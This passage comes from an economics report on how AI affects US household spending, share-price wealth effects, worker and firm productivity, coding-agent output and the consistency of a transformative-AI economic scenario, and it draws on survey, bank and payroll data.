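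Economists at the bank Barclays call the K-shaped story exaggerated. They find that between 2019 and 2024, real disposable income grew by 14% for the poorest fifth of households and 15% for the very richest, while upper-middle-income households gained less. Those figures end before 2025, when the gap in wage growth reopened.

The economist Pascal Noel presented *Micro-Level Evidence of a K-Shaped Economy* at a New York Fed symposium in April 2026. Its bank-account data, from the JPMorgan Chase Institute, show no K-shaped divergence in cash reserves. Spending was growing at similar rates across income groups, with a cumulative difference of about one percentage point since January 2023 in the New York Fed's own series. The New York Fed published the much larger gap a few weeks later.

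Bank of America's card data, by contrast, show a clear gap from mid-2025, when spending by the lowest-income third of its customers fell slightly while spending by the highest-income third kept growing. The data cover actual purchases, but only by one bank's customers. Overall, the evidence suggests that rich households have increased their spending somewhat faster than other households since 2023, but that the difference is much smaller than Moody's estimates imply.

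The gap then narrowed in the summer of 2026. Axios' *The closing of the U.S. economy's K-shaped gap* (2026) reports that spending by Bank of America's lower-income customers was growing by 5.4% a year, compared with 4.9% for its middle-income customers. The bank PNC found that the difference in spending growth between its richest and poorest customers had shrunk from a peak of 5 percentage points to 0.1. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent declared the K-shaped economy over.

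Some of this was temporary. Bank of America's chief US economist, Aditya Bhave, gave three reasons: more jobs or lower tax withholding, a fall in petrol prices in June, and a comparison with the previous summer, when the gap had just opened (Fortune, 2026). Spending by the top 5% was still growing faster than everyone else's. Mark Gertler of New York University called the result a "tilted K", in which the lower arm points forward while the upper arm still points up (Ramirez Uribe, 2026, *Bessent said the K-shaped economy 'is over.' Here's what financial experts say*).

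The autumn data are mixed. Xinhua's *Affluent Americans drive retail growth amid high inflation* (2026) reports that spending on American Express cards, whose holders are relatively affluent, rose 8% over the year to the third quarter. Discount stores also beat their sales forecasts in August as poorer shoppers looked for bargains. The economist Dean Baker told Xinhua that real wages were falling and so could not be driving consumption.

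The economy grew at an annual rate of 3.4% in the third quarter, but Marketplace's *The economy grew 3.4% this summer* (2026) notes that the household saving rate fell to 3.8% in September, from about 5% a year earlier. Rich people who feel wealthier save less, but so do poorer people struggling with higher prices, and the overall rate doesn't show how much of the fall came from each group.

### How AI reaches household spending through share prices

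AI has so far affected the spending of the rich mainly through the stock market. The top 20% by income own almost 90% of company shares and mutual funds. Seven companies account for about two-fifths of the rise in the value of American public companies since ChatGPT appeared, according to *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (Furman, 2026). *AI wealth effect* (Peck and Phillips, 2026) reports that the value of households' shares rose by $10.71 trillion in the second quarter of 2026.

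Economists measure the wealth effect as how much more people spend each year for each extra dollar of wealth. It is only a few cents, because people expect their wealth to last for many years. At 2.7 cents, a household whose shares rise by $100,000 spends $2,700 more a year.

Econbrowser's *An AI Boom Reversal* (2026) cites the 2.7-cent figure from Bigot and Espic of the Banque de France, who estimate that higher share prices produced about half of the 2% growth in American consumption in 2025. On econjared, the economist Jared Bernstein uses 3 to 4 cents per dollar of gains, and calculates that a $15 trillion rise in share values would eventually add more than $500 billion a year to spending, or 1.5% of GDP.

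Some estimates cover only technology shares. Pantheon calculated that households gained $3.8 trillion from shares in seven large technology companies in 2025, and that this added 0.3 percentage points to GDP growth, according to Fortune (2026). Oxford Economics expected a year of gains in technology shares to add nearly $250 billion to annual consumption, more than a fifth of the total increase, according to Fortune (2025).

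Furman, who chaired President Obama's Council of Economic Advisers, has since argued for a much smaller effect of about 1 cent. Baker (2026), in *Mysteries of the AI Bubble*, says Furman's reason is that consumption is not unusually high as a share of GDP, despite the huge rise in share prices since the pandemic. Baker suggests that some of the missing spending may have gone into housing. Someone may sell shares to buy a bigger house, but national accounts count a new house as investment, not consumption. The low saving rate also suggests that the effect could be larger than 1 cent.

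The wealth effect raises the level of spending, so it adds to growth only while share prices are rising and for a year or two afterwards, as people adjust their spending. If share prices levelled off, the rich would keep spending more than before the boom, but their spending would stop growing faster than their incomes.

For the same reason, a take-off would need a very large rise in share prices for the wealth effect to sustain demand by itself. In the extreme scenario, the gap in spending was about $24 for every $100 of GDP on the no-AI path. At 2.7 cents of spending per dollar of wealth, filling that gap would take about $890 of extra share wealth. American shares are now worth about $240 for every $100 of GDP, on Baker's figures, so prices would have to rise to nearly five times their present level. If they rose in line with capital income, which grows by about 80% in that scenario, the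 extra wealth would generate only about $5 of the $24. Share prices could rise much faster than profits for a while, but demand that relied on such a bubble would be fragile.

### How much the boom has added to GDP

Furman estimated the combined effect of the data-centre build-out and the stock boom with FRB/US, a 284-equation model the Federal Reserve uses for forecasting. He simulated recent history without either and compared the result with what actually happened.

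By the third quarter of 2026, spending on data centres and their equipment was 1.3% of GDP above its earlier trend. About three-quarters of this extra spending went on imports, so the build-out had raised GDP by about 0.3%. With the rise in AI share prices included, GDP is about 0.6% higher and the unemployment rate about 0.3 percentage points lower. The Fed also raises interest rates in the simulation, which holds back house building and other investment.

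The estimate covers only demand and leaves out productivity gains from AI. Furman warns in *What If?* that the model tends to produce small responses and poorly represents differences between consumers and the financial system, both of which matter a great deal in a K-shaped economy.

The Economic Policy Institute's *How AI spending is impacting the U.S. economy* puts the combined contribution of AI investment and stock-driven consumption to GDP growth much higher, at more than a percentage point. It treats the share of imports as an open question, whereas on Furman's figures imports are the main reason the build-out has added so little. In both estimates, the stock market matters at least as much as the data centres.

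### What a fall in share prices would do

Baker considers a 30% fall, which would wipe out about $24 trillion of wealth. The table shows how far yearly spending would eventually fall at each estimate of the wealth effect, assuming GDP of about $33.6 trillion.

| Wealth effect per dollar | Fall in yearly spending | As a share of GDP |
|---|---|---|
| 1 cent (Furman's later estimate) | $240 billion | 0.7% |
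| 2.7 cents (Bigot and Espic) | $650 billion | 1.9% |
| 3 cents (Baker) | $720 billion | 2.1% |
| 4 cents (top of Bernstein's range) | $960 billion | 2.9% |

These figures are somewhat too high for the United States, because foreigners own some of the shares. Baker thinks a fall of this size, together with a collapse in AI investment, would almost certainly cause a recession. In Furman's simulation, losing the data-centre boom and the gains in AI share prices lowers growth by only about half a percentage point in the next year and a quarter of a point in the year after, because lower imports would offset most of the fall in investment and the Fed would cut interest rates.

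Econbrowser also says that lower share prices alone would probably not make GDP shrink, because consumption had grown by 2.5% in the year to the third quarter. But a disorderly fall could make households and firms so uncertain that they cut spending further. *Downside Risk to the Stock Market and Consumption* (Mitra and Rapach, 2026) projects substantial declines in consumption if the S&P 500 falls by 25%, 35% or 50%.

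The end of the dot-com boom in 2000 led to a recession. In 2022, by contrast, consumption kept growing even though Americans' share wealth fell by a quarter relative to GDP, according to The Economist's *Rich and retail investors keep pouring cash into stocks*. But the job market was strong that year, and pay was rising fast for the lowest-paid workers. In late 2026 households had less to fall back on, because real wages were falling and the saving rate was below 4%. Share wealth is also 50% larger relative to GDP than it was in 2000.

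### Salaries and fortunes at the top

AI could reduce the incomes of the top tenth, even if their spending sustains demand today. A household needs about $250,000 a year to be in this group, which two senior professionals can earn between them. Opportunity America's *How Rich and Poor Spend and Earn Their Money* (2015) found that the top tenth received the vast majority of their income from wages and another 10% from other sources, mainly self-employment. The figures are old, and surveys miss much of the capital income of the very rich, so wages may make up a smaller share now. But most households in the top tenth probably still earn their income much more like a well-paid lawyer than like the founder of a technology company.

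In the extreme scenario, pay for cognitive work is 11.5% below the no-AI path, while each dollar of capital earns about 28% more. A couple with $240,000 in salaries and $60,000 in capital income would lose $27,600 in pay and gain $16,800 from their capital, leaving them $10,800 worse off even if both keep their jobs. If they earn equal salaries and one is laid off, their income would fall by almost 40%. A household with $60,000 in salary and $240,000 in capital income would be about $60,000 better off.

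In this scenario, a household whose members keep their jobs is better off only if capital provides more than about 29% of its income. The households in the upper arm of the K would therefore be a much smaller group than today's top tenth. Suppose the top tenth do 30% of consumer spending, and salaried households account for two-thirds of that. If those salaried households cut their spending by 10%, the remaining wealthy households would have to spend 20% more to keep the total unchanged.

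Unemployment insurance would help laid-off professionals only briefly. Noel calculates that the system could easily process 10 million additional claims in a year. But benefits usually last six months. That might be long enough to retrain a lorry driver, but it is far too short to replace a university degree.

Most spending data group households by income, so they cannot separate salaried professionals from owners of large fortunes. Horwich notes that people with large fortunes can borrow against their assets and spend heavily while reporting little income. Some of the biggest spenders may therefore not appear in the top tenth by income. Data that ranked households by wealth would be a better test of whether owners of capital could sustain demand without well-paid office workers.

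In Bank of America's figures from August 2026, spending by the top 5% was still growing faster than anyone else's, although their wage growth had slowed, which suggests that they were relying more on their wealth. A successful take-off would cut professionals' pay but raise share prices, and a failed one would do the opposite, so professionals who own many shares are partly protected either way. In a scenario like Citrini's, they would lose both pay and share value.

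## Testing whether productivity gains are concentrated

People who say that AI's productivity gains are concentrated at the top may mean that the best workers gain most, or that a few firms, a few industries or rich consumers do. Each claim needs its own data:

| Claim | Data that would test it | Result that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| The best workers gain most | Output of people at different skill levels, with and without AI | AI widens the gap between strong and weak workers |
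| A few firms gain most | Firms' productivity, sales and pay before and after they adopt AI | Adopters pull away from similar firms that held back |
| A few industries gain most | Output per hour in each industry | A small part of the economy produces most of the growth and uses AI heavily |
| Rich consumers gain most | What people at each income level pay for AI services and how much they value them | The rich gain more relative to their income |

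One of these claims can be true while the others are false. If only a few companies bought an AI assistant and it mainly helped their weakest staff, the gains would be concentrated among firms but not among workers. Higher output doesn't guarantee higher pay. In the Danish data described earlier, the time that workers saved with chatbots did little to raise their earnings.

### Early trials favoured beginners

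In the customer-support study mentioned earlier, the economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond followed 5,172 agents whose employer introduced an AI assistant. With the assistant, agents resolved 15% more issues per hour on average. Novices and less skilled agents improved by 30% to 34%, while the most experienced agents gained little. The assistant had learned from the conversations of successful agents, so it gave beginners advice that experienced agents didn't need.

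Cruces, Fernández Meijide and colleagues (2026), in *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?*, list several early studies with the same pattern:

| Work | Participants | Average effect of AI | Who gained most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer support | 5,172 agents | 15% more issues resolved per hour | Novices and less skilled agents |
| Professional writing | 444 graduates | Quality up 0.45 SD, time down 0.83 SD | Weaker writers |
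| Consulting | 758 consultants | 12% more tasks, each 25% faster | The weaker half (43%, against 17% for the stronger half) |
| Programming | 4,867 developers | 26% more tasks | Less experienced developers |

Standard deviation (SD) measures how much people differ. A gain of 0.45 SD would lift an average writer above about two-thirds of those working without AI.

These studies compared people in similar jobs, who usually have similar education. Cruces and colleagues tested whether AI also narrows the gap between people with different amounts of schooling. In late 2025 they recruited 1,174 Argentine adults, some with a high school diploma and others who had completed at least most of a degree. Everyone read an email from a fictional boss, analysed several documents and wrote a reply that diagnosed a business problem and proposed a solution. A randomly chosen group had an assistant based on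 GPT-4.1.

Both groups scored much higher with AI, and the more educated group's lead shrank from 0.55 SD to 0.14 SD.

Participants then answered questions about the problem without AI. Those who had used the assistant did no worse than those who hadn't, and the less educated did slightly better, so they had not simply copied its answers. But a 0.20 SD gap between the education groups remained among people who had used AI. The experiment took about 21 minutes, so it cannot show whether AI replaces years of experience in a job.

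### When stronger workers gain more

In a trial with Kenyan entrepreneurs, an AI business adviser also widened the gap between businesses. It had no significant effect on average profits, but businesses that were already doing well did better and weaker ones did worse. In another study, consultants who used AI on a task beyond its abilities were less likely to get the right answer than those who worked without it.

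*Verified, not generated* (2026) attributes the difference to who judges the AI's output. AI narrows gaps when it supplies expertise that weaker workers lack or does a task reliably, but widens them when users must decide which advice to accept. The Kenyan entrepreneurs received open-ended advice and had to choose what to act on, while the customer-support assistant offered replies based on what had already worked.

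The ability to judge AI output may differ from ordinary expertise. In *Generative AI and the Productivity Divide*, Anand and Idan (2026) randomly assigned people to study a technical subject with AI or with traditional resources. AI raised average performance, but neither grades nor prior knowledge predicted who gained. Gains depended on how well people could get useful answers from the AI and check them. Those who did this well gained a lot, while others gained little or did worse. Giving participants concept maps reduced the differences, so an employer could probably spread the gains more evenly by designing the workflow well.

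### Coding agents

Programming is the best place to look for a shift towards experts, because AI tools there have advanced from suggesting lines of code to carrying out whole tasks. Some early evidence did show experts benefiting more. For *Who is using AI to code?* (2025), Daniotti and colleagues trained a program to recognize AI-written code in more than 80 million contributions to open-source Python projects from 2019 to 2024. Utrecht University's summary, *Productivity of AI use in software coding not equal among users*, reports that AI had raised output by 3.6% by the end of 2024. Less experienced programmers used AI for 37% of their code and experienced ones for 27%, but only the experienced ones became more productive.

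By contrast, AI made experienced open-source developers about 20% slower in an early 2025 trial by METR, an AI evaluation organization. That figure is now out of date, and METR has been unable to replace it with a reliable one. According to METR (2026), many developers declined to join a follow-up experiment because they did not want to work without AI. If AI helps these developers most, the experiment understates AI's benefits.

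*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer asked staff to use AI to double their output within a year. Output was measured in pull requests, which are proposed changes to a program's code. The company reached the target after ten months.

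The study compared each developer's output before and after they started using AI, with colleagues whose AI use did not change as a control for company-wide trends. It estimates that AI had raised a typical developer's output by about 46% by April 2026. The true effect could be larger, because this method leaves out any benefit that reached everyone at once, such as better models.

The gains were similar across seniority levels. Starting to use AI raised output by 27% for ordinary engineers, 42% for senior engineers and 39% for staff engineers, the next level up. These differences were small enough to be due to chance. Managers' output rose by 86%, perhaps because AI let people who had stopped writing much code contribute again.

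Gains varied far more with how much developers used AI. The quarter who used it most roughly tripled their output, average users gained 5% to 26%, and light users gained nothing. Some of the heaviest users' output may have been about to rise anyway, so these figures do not show that a light user could triple their output by using AI more.

*Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents* (Murphy-Hill, Butler and Savelieva, 2026) studied tens of thousands of engineers at Microsoft. Those who adopted coding agents completed about 24% more pull requests than they would have otherwise. Engineers were much more likely to try an agent if many colleagues in their part of the company already used it. Productivity gaps could therefore open between equally skilled teams, at least for a while.

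*Fragmented Markers, Mixed Results* (2026), a systematic review of studies of coding assistants, identifies six that consider developers' experience. Five suggest that juniors benefit more, while the results for senior developers range from gains that only they saw to lower productivity. Overall, the evidence does not show that coding agents have shifted the advantage to experts. Skill and persistence in using AI seem to matter more than seniority.

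These studies cover people who have jobs. An AI that makes junior programmers more productive could still lead firms to hire fewer of them, as the American payroll data suggest.

### More code without much more software

Writing code is only one step in making software. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, measured several steps using data on more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers share and manage code. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similar developer from a year earlier. For developers who adopted all three generations of tools, from autocomplete to autonomous agents, they estimate these increases:

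| Step | Output, as a multiple of output without AI |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 |
| Pull requests | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases (published versions) | 1.3 |

The gains shrink because people still have to decide what to build, review the code and prepare it for release. Demirer and colleagues estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI's output at one step and human effort at the next, lower than the 0.3 that Jones and Tonetti use for the whole economy.

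Suppose that code and human review are equally important in making a finished product, and both start at 1. With an elasticity of 0.25:

output = (½ × code⁻³ + ½ × review⁻³)^(−1/3)

If AI doubles the amount of code while the amount of review stays the same, output rises by 21%. Unlimited code would raise output by only 26%. If programmers stopped writing code and spent all their time reviewing it, review would double and output could rise to about 2.5 times its original level. Much of the gain depends on moving people to the work that AI has not taken over, as with automation in the wider economy.

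At the company He and colleagues studied, the number of pull requests tripled but the number of reviewers rose by only half. The company dealt with this mainly by automating review. The share of pull requests that a person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share that AI reviewed rose from 19% to 84%. Developers did not undo a larger share of changes, but some defects take longer to appear. If automated review proves good enough, review will be less of a bottleneck than the GitHub estimates imply.

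Demirer and colleagues also looked at four app marketplaces and found more new apps since mid-2025, but no increase in use of new apps during their first three months. A larger share of new apps failed to attract even a small audience. The newer apps may have been worse, or people may need time to discover them. The study covers little of the software that companies write for their own use, which doesn't need to attract customers.

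These bottlenecks affect who benefits. When code is plentiful and reviewers are scarce, good reviewers become more valuable, as do companies that already have customers. AI could therefore raise output most among junior programmers but raise pay most among senior ones. A study that only counts pull requests would not show the effect on pay.

### Which firms adopt AI and which profit from it

AI use is more common among large firms and in a few industries. According to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026), 19.8% of American businesses used AI in early May 2026. The share was about 37% among firms with at least 250 employees, 40% in the information sector, 34% in finance and insurance, and about 14% in retail. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* reports AI use rates of 50% to 60% among very large firms in information, finance and professional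 services in the winter of 2025–26.

Long-run charts of these figures exaggerate how fast AI has spread, because the Census Bureau broadened its question in November 2025. It used to ask firms whether they used AI "in producing goods or services". It now asks about "any business function", which includes uses such as drafting marketing emails. Among firms that use AI, 57% use it in no more than three business functions.

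The gap between large and small firms is wider for more advanced uses. FM magazine's *Companies’ financial value from AI holds firm in 2026* (2026) reports on a global McKinsey survey. Among companies with at least $1 billion in revenue, the share expanding their use of AI agents in at least one business function rose from 27% to 40% in a year. Among smaller companies, the share stayed at 22%.

Adoption has not yet led to higher profits at most companies. In McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* (2026), 37% of companies reported any effect of AI on operating profit, little changed from a year earlier, although eight in ten respondents said AI had made them personally more productive. People may overestimate how much time they save, or spend the saved time on work that brings in no revenue. Competition could also pass the gains on to customers. If every accounting firm can do a tax return in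 half the time, fees will fall and clients will receive most of the benefit. Flat profits are therefore weak evidence that AI has failed to raise productivity, but they are evidence against most adopters making large gains for their owners.

*Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia, asking them directly about productivity. 69% of their firms used AI, but nine in ten executives reported no effect on employment or productivity over the previous three years. On average, executives expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4% over the next three years, which is less than half a percent a year. That would be too little for a take-off, though a few firms could have very large gains even if the average is small.

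In the same survey, younger and more productive firms were more likely to use AI. This could mean that AI is helping the best firms pull ahead, or that well-run firms adopt new technologies early. To tell these apart, economists would need to compare firms that were equally productive and growing equally fast before some of them adopted AI. If AI concentrates gains, the early adopters' productivity and market share should rise relative to the others and stay higher even after the others adopt it. Linking the firms' data to payroll records would show whether the adopters' employees shared in the gains.

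Even so, established companies may not be the main winners. In the study by He and colleagues, AI raised output by 44% in code projects started since 2022 but by only about 12% in older ones, an effect too small to distinguish from zero. A bank with decades-old software could therefore gain less from the same AI than a start-up. But the older projects also used older programming technology, and all the projects belonged to one company, so the result is only weak evidence about competition between firms.

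### Productivity growth by industry

American productivity has grown faster recently than it did in the 2010s. *Q1 2026* (Fleming, 2026) reports that output per hour in businesses outside farming rose by 2.5% over the year to the end of 2025 and by 2.9% over the year to the first quarter of 2026. *Productivity and Costs* (Bureau of Labor Statistics, 2026) reports a rise of 2.4% over the year to the third quarter of 2026. Since late 2019, growth has averaged 2.3% a year, which is above the 1.5% average of the previous business cycle and close to the 2.2% average since 1947.

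In the third quarter alone, productivity grew at an annual rate of 4.9%, the fastest since 2020. That would be remarkable if it lasted, but quarterly figures are volatile, and the first estimate for the same quarter was 3.6%. Labour's share of output fell to 52.7%, the lowest since the series began in 1947. (This series covers a different set of incomes from the 60% share in the models discussed earlier, so only its direction is comparable.)

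Economists at the Kansas City Fed examined which industries accounted for productivity growth between the third quarter of 2022 and the second quarter of 2025. If industries are ranked from the weakest contribution to the strongest, the first 64% of the economy contributed nothing on balance. The other 36% produced all the growth, about 2.5% a year. Growth in the 2010s was slower, at 1.2%, but came from a wider range of industries.

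Technology produced an important part of this growth. The four largest contributors were retail, information, professional and technical services, and real estate. Within information, the gains came mostly from data processing, web hosting, and publishing (which includes software). In professional and technical services, they came largely from computer systems design.

But AI adoption does not explain the ranking well. Industries where more firms use AI had faster productivity growth, and differences in adoption account for 19% of the variation in that growth, but only 3% of the variation in how much each industry added to the national pickup. Retail was one of the largest contributors, although few retailers use AI.

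The economist Chad Syverson reached a similar result with different data in an essay for the Economic Innovation Group (2026). Sectors that used more AI had a larger rise in their contribution to national productivity growth, but the relationship was weak enough that it could be due to chance. Excluding retail would make it more than twice as strong, but Syverson warns against this because removing whichever industry fits worst can make almost any pattern look convincing.

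Technology companies can also become more productive without using AI themselves. Fortune (2026) reports that Stephen Brown of Capital Economics concluded that AI was contributing a lot to productivity because output in information and communication technology rose in the third quarter of 2025 while employment fell. But a company that rents out computing power produces more per employee when demand for computing rises, whether or not its staff use AI. Brown's figures are therefore good evidence of an AI boom but weaker evidence that AI is making other work more efficient.

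### Separating AI from the business cycle and investment

A full restaurant serves more meals per hour than a half-empty one with the same staff and kitchen. National productivity also rises when demand is strong and firms use their workers and machines more intensively. Economists therefore adjust for changes in this intensity before they look for an effect of technology.

They also separate the effect of investment:

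growth in output per hour = TFP growth + capital share × growth in capital per hour

If output per hour grows by 2.2%, capital per hour grows by 2.5% and capital receives 40% of income, then investment explains 1 percentage point of the growth in output per hour (40% of 2.5%). The remaining 1.2 points are growth in total factor productivity (TFP). A full calculation would also include changes in workers' education and experience, which this one leaves out.

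The San Francisco Fed's *Have We Entered an Era of High Productivity Growth?* (2026) compares output per hour with a series for total factor productivity (TFP) that also adjusts for how intensively firms use workers and machines. Since 2022, output per hour has grown clearly faster than TFP. Hamza Abdelrahman and Andrew Foerster use a statistical model to estimate whether the economy is in a period of high or low productivity growth. At the end of 2025, the estimated probability of a high-growth period was 57% based on output per hour, but only 21% based on TFP.

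Syverson reads the data more favourably and says that the recent pickup also appears in TFP. The two accounts may differ partly because of the adjustment for how intensively firms use workers and machines. AI could still play a large role even if TFP growth were low. If a company rents computing power to do its bookkeeping, it uses more capital per worker, so much of the rise in output per hour would be attributed to investment.

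The 1990s are a reason not to dismiss AI too early. When Abdelrahman and Foerster ran their model on data ending in 1997, the results were also mixed, and output per hour looked stronger than TFP. The computer boom became obvious only later, although a false start would have produced the same early results.

The timing suggests that AI didn't start the productivity pickup. Syverson dates it to mid-2022, before ChatGPT appeared and when AI investment was still small. People were changing jobs and starting businesses at an unusual rate after the pandemic, which could have moved workers to more productive employers. AI may have started to contribute since then.

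Multiplying the mid-2026 starting values in *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, with the higher figure for the gain on each instance, gives a rough idea of how much:

0.6 × 0.14 × 0.10 × 0.45 = 0.004

AI had therefore raised productivity by about 0.4% in total. Output per hour has grown about 0.7 percentage points a year faster since mid-2022 than in the 2010s, which adds up to nearly 3% over four years. On these figures, AI accounts for little more than a tenth of that extra growth. In the paper's scenarios, extra investment more than doubles the effect on GDP, so counting that investment could raise AI's share to about a third.

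Official statistics may also miss some of what AI has already done. Suppose a firm with 100 employees assigns five of them to reorganize its work around AI for a year. Their work has lasting value, but the statistics count their wages as a cost and record no output from it. Measured productivity falls by about 5%. Once the new methods work, output rises, and the statistics overstate productivity because they leave out the earlier investment. Syverson and two co-authors call this pattern the productivity J-curve, and found that with earlier technologies the understatement could last more than a decade. The J-curve is a reason to be patient with weak data, but it is hard to disprove, because believers in any disappointing technology could say that its benefits are still on the way.

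### Self-driving cars and who can use them

Consumers gain from AI when it makes things cheaper or better. At the New York Fed's symposium, Noel presented a simulation of Chicago with widely available self-driving cars. The model includes cars, buses, trains and ride-hailing, and people in it can change how and when they travel as roads become more congested. It assumes that time in a car becomes half as unpleasant, because people can work or sleep, and that anyone can hail a self-driving car for about what it costs to run their own.

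The average person gains about $3,000 a year and takes 20% more trips. Half of the gain comes from cheaper travel and half from more pleasant journeys. Travel times rise by 6%, so congestion cancels only 4% of the potential benefit.

People at all income levels gain. Poorer people benefit mainly because they can now afford to travel by car, and richer people because their time is worth more. If everyone gained $3,000, that would be 10% of a $30,000 income but only 1% of a $300,000 income, so inequality in living standards would fall.

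In a second version, only the richest 40% of people have access to self-driving cars, while everyone suffers from the extra traffic. This could happen if a few ride-hailing companies faced little competition and kept prices high. Inequality rises in this version, although Noel does not consider the result K-shaped.

The results are highly preliminary, and their size is doubtful. The researchers guessed that the unpleasantness of driving would halve, and they plan to test that guess. They also value all the time Americans spend in cars at $87 billion a year, or roughly $250 a person, which is hard to reconcile with a gain of about $1,500 a person from more pleasant journeys. The simulation covers only travellers, and part of the saving comes from not paying a driver, so a taxi driver could gain as a passenger but lose far more as a worker.

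### Free and cheap AI services

GDP counts what people pay for a service, which can be much less than the service is worth to them. If a chatbot subscription costs $20 a month and the user would have paid up to $100, GDP includes the $20 but not the other $80. If a free chatbot answers a tax question that an accountant would have charged $200 to answer, recorded spending on advice falls by $200, even if the answer is just as good. GDP recovers when the user spends the $200 on something else, but it still doesn't include the value of the free answer.

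The missing benefits could be spread fairly evenly. A lawyer's family can already get legal advice and pay for private tutors, so a chatbot may add little. For a family that could afford neither, the chatbot might provide their first useful advice. In the experiment by Cruces and colleagues, less educated people likewise gained more when everyone had the same assistant.

But people will not all have the same assistant. At the company that He and colleagues studied, average spending on one coding agent reached $856 per developer per month by April 2026. Few households could pay that much for help with their taxes or their children's education. The benefits will spread widely if free services stay close to the best ones in quality, but if the most useful AI needs a lot of computing, employers and rich households will get much more of it.

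Researchers could measure how much people benefit from AI services by offering people at each income level money to give them up for a month. They would have to compare the amounts people ask for with their incomes, because $100 matters less to a rich person, who will ask for more to give up the same service. They should also test how good the AI's advice is, since users may value a confident answer that is wrong.

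An excellent free AI tutor and legal adviser would make a laid-off office worker better off, but the worker would still have to pay for housing and childcare from a smaller income. Statistics that included the value of free AI would show faster growth and perhaps less inequality in living standards, but income growth could still be K-shaped.

### A verdict on each claim

AI has more often narrowed differences in performance between workers than widened them, so it is wrong to claim as a general rule that the best workers gain most. Newer studies of coding agents also show no clear advantage for senior staff. A scenario in which AI favours a small group of workers would be more plausible if the group were people who use AI intensively and judge its output well, or people whose approval everyone else's work depends on.

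It is plausible but unproven that productivity gains from AI are concentrated in a few firms. Large companies adopt AI more and are moving ahead with agents, but most adopters report little or no effect on productivity or profits. The clearest winners so far are the companies that supply AI and its chips, which account for much of the rise in share prices. Their success doesn't show that a few of their customers will dominate other industries.

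The claim that productivity gains are concentrated is the best supported of the four, because recent growth came largely from a few industries. The evidence that AI caused this concentration is weak, because retail contributed so much of the growth and productivity picked up so early. A scenario can reasonably start with rapid gains in software and professional services, but it should not treat all productivity growth since 2022 as the first stage of an AI take-off.

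There is little evidence that rich consumers gain most, and some reason to expect the opposite for services that are cheap and available to everyone. The outcome depends mainly on what companies charge for the best AI. Anyone proposing a scenario in which only the rich benefit as consumers therefore needs to explain why competition would not lower those prices.

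## Checking one published scenario from start to finish

*Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* gives enough numbers for its extreme scenario to check whether the parts are consistent with each other and to estimate who could buy the output. The paper models neither saving nor household spending, so it does not do this itself. This report's rounded calculations below combine the paper's results for January 2030 with Imas's values for the MPCs.

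Let GDP on the no-AI path be $100 in January 2030. Each of these dollars represents about $335 billion at 2025 prices, since Anthropic's *What will our economic future look like?* puts GDP in the extreme scenario at $44.4 trillion. According to Anthropic, some economists who reviewed the model thought the extreme scenario was better read as a thought experiment.

### Income

GDP in the extreme scenario is $132.40. The labour share is 45.2%, so workers receive $59.80, almost exactly the $60 they would have received without AI. Capital income is the other 54.8%, or $72.60, up from $40.

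| | No AI | Extreme |
|---|---|---|
| GDP | $100 | $132.40 |
| Pay in cognitive occupations | $37.40 | $25.80 |
| Pay in other occupations | $22.60 | $34.50 |
| Capital income | $40 | $72.60 |
| Capital income after replacing worn-out capital | $22.60 | $45.40 |

The two groups' pay adds up to $60.30 instead of $59.80, so the incomes in the table exceed GDP by about 50 cents. This is probably because employers briefly pay some cognitive workers more than their work is worth before laying them off. The paper allows for such a discrepancy, up to half a percent of GDP.

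The capital stock provides another check on capital income. Without AI, $348 of capital earns 11.5% a year, or $40, before wear and tear. In the extreme scenario, the stock is 56.3% larger, at $544, and earns about 13.3%. This again gives roughly $72.60, so the income side of the scenario is consistent.

The last row helps show how much owners could spend. About 5% of capital wears out each year, so owners must set aside $27.20 to keep the stock at its new size. They can spend or invest the remaining $45.40.

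### Consumption

Suppose workers spend 90% of all their income and owners spend 20%. Without AI, consumption is

0.9 × $60 + 0.2 × $40 = $62

or 62% of GDP. In the extreme scenario, it is

0.9 × $60 + 0.2 × $72.60 = $68.50

or about 52% of GDP. Households consume 10% more than they would have without AI, but the economy produces 32% more.

For consumption to remain at 62% of GDP, it would have to reach $82.10. Workers would still spend $54, so owners would have to spend $28.10, up from $8 without AI. That is 39% of their income, or 62% of what they have left after replacing worn-out capital. (The 53% calculated earlier was higher because it held other spending fixed, whereas here investment and government purchases grow along with GDP.)

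At an MPC of 0.2, owners would already spend $14.50, so they would have to spend another $13.60. The wealth effect calculated earlier would account for only about $5 of that.

Nobody knows the right MPCs for such an economy, but the result depends only on the difference between them:

fall in consumption's share of GDP = fall in the labour share × (workers' MPC − owners' MPC)

Multiplying a 14.8 percentage point fall in the labour share by a difference of 0.7 gives 10.4 points. The table shows the results for other values.

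| MPC of workers / owners | Consumption without AI, share of GDP | Consumption in the extreme scenario, share of GDP | Share of income owners must spend to prevent the fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 / 0.05 | 59% | 46% | 29% |
| 0.9 / 0.2 | 62% | 52% | 39% |
| 0.8 / 0.4 | 64% | 58% | 51% |
| 0.9 / 0.4 | 70% | 63% | 53% |
| 0.7 / 0.5 | 62% | 59% | 55% |

In every row, owners' income rises by 81%, but they have to at least double their spending to keep consumption's share of GDP constant. The required change is small if owners already spend half their income and very large if they spend almost none of it.

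Assuming that all workers have the same MPC makes little difference. If cognitive workers spent 80% of their pay and other workers 95%, the shift in pay between the two groups would raise consumption by about $2.

On these figures, the scenario needs much more spending by the rich only if consumption has to keep its share of GDP. But that share must fall to make room for the investment the scenario requires.

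### Investment

The capital in the scenario has to be built between mid-2026 and January 2030. The steps are:

1. GDP rises by 40% over these three and a half years, so it starts at about $94.60.
2. Capital is 3.5 times GDP at the start, or about $330.
3. Capital ends at $544, an increase of $214, or $61 a year.
4. Replacing 5% of the average stock of $437 costs another $22 a year.
5. Gross investment is therefore about $83 a year.
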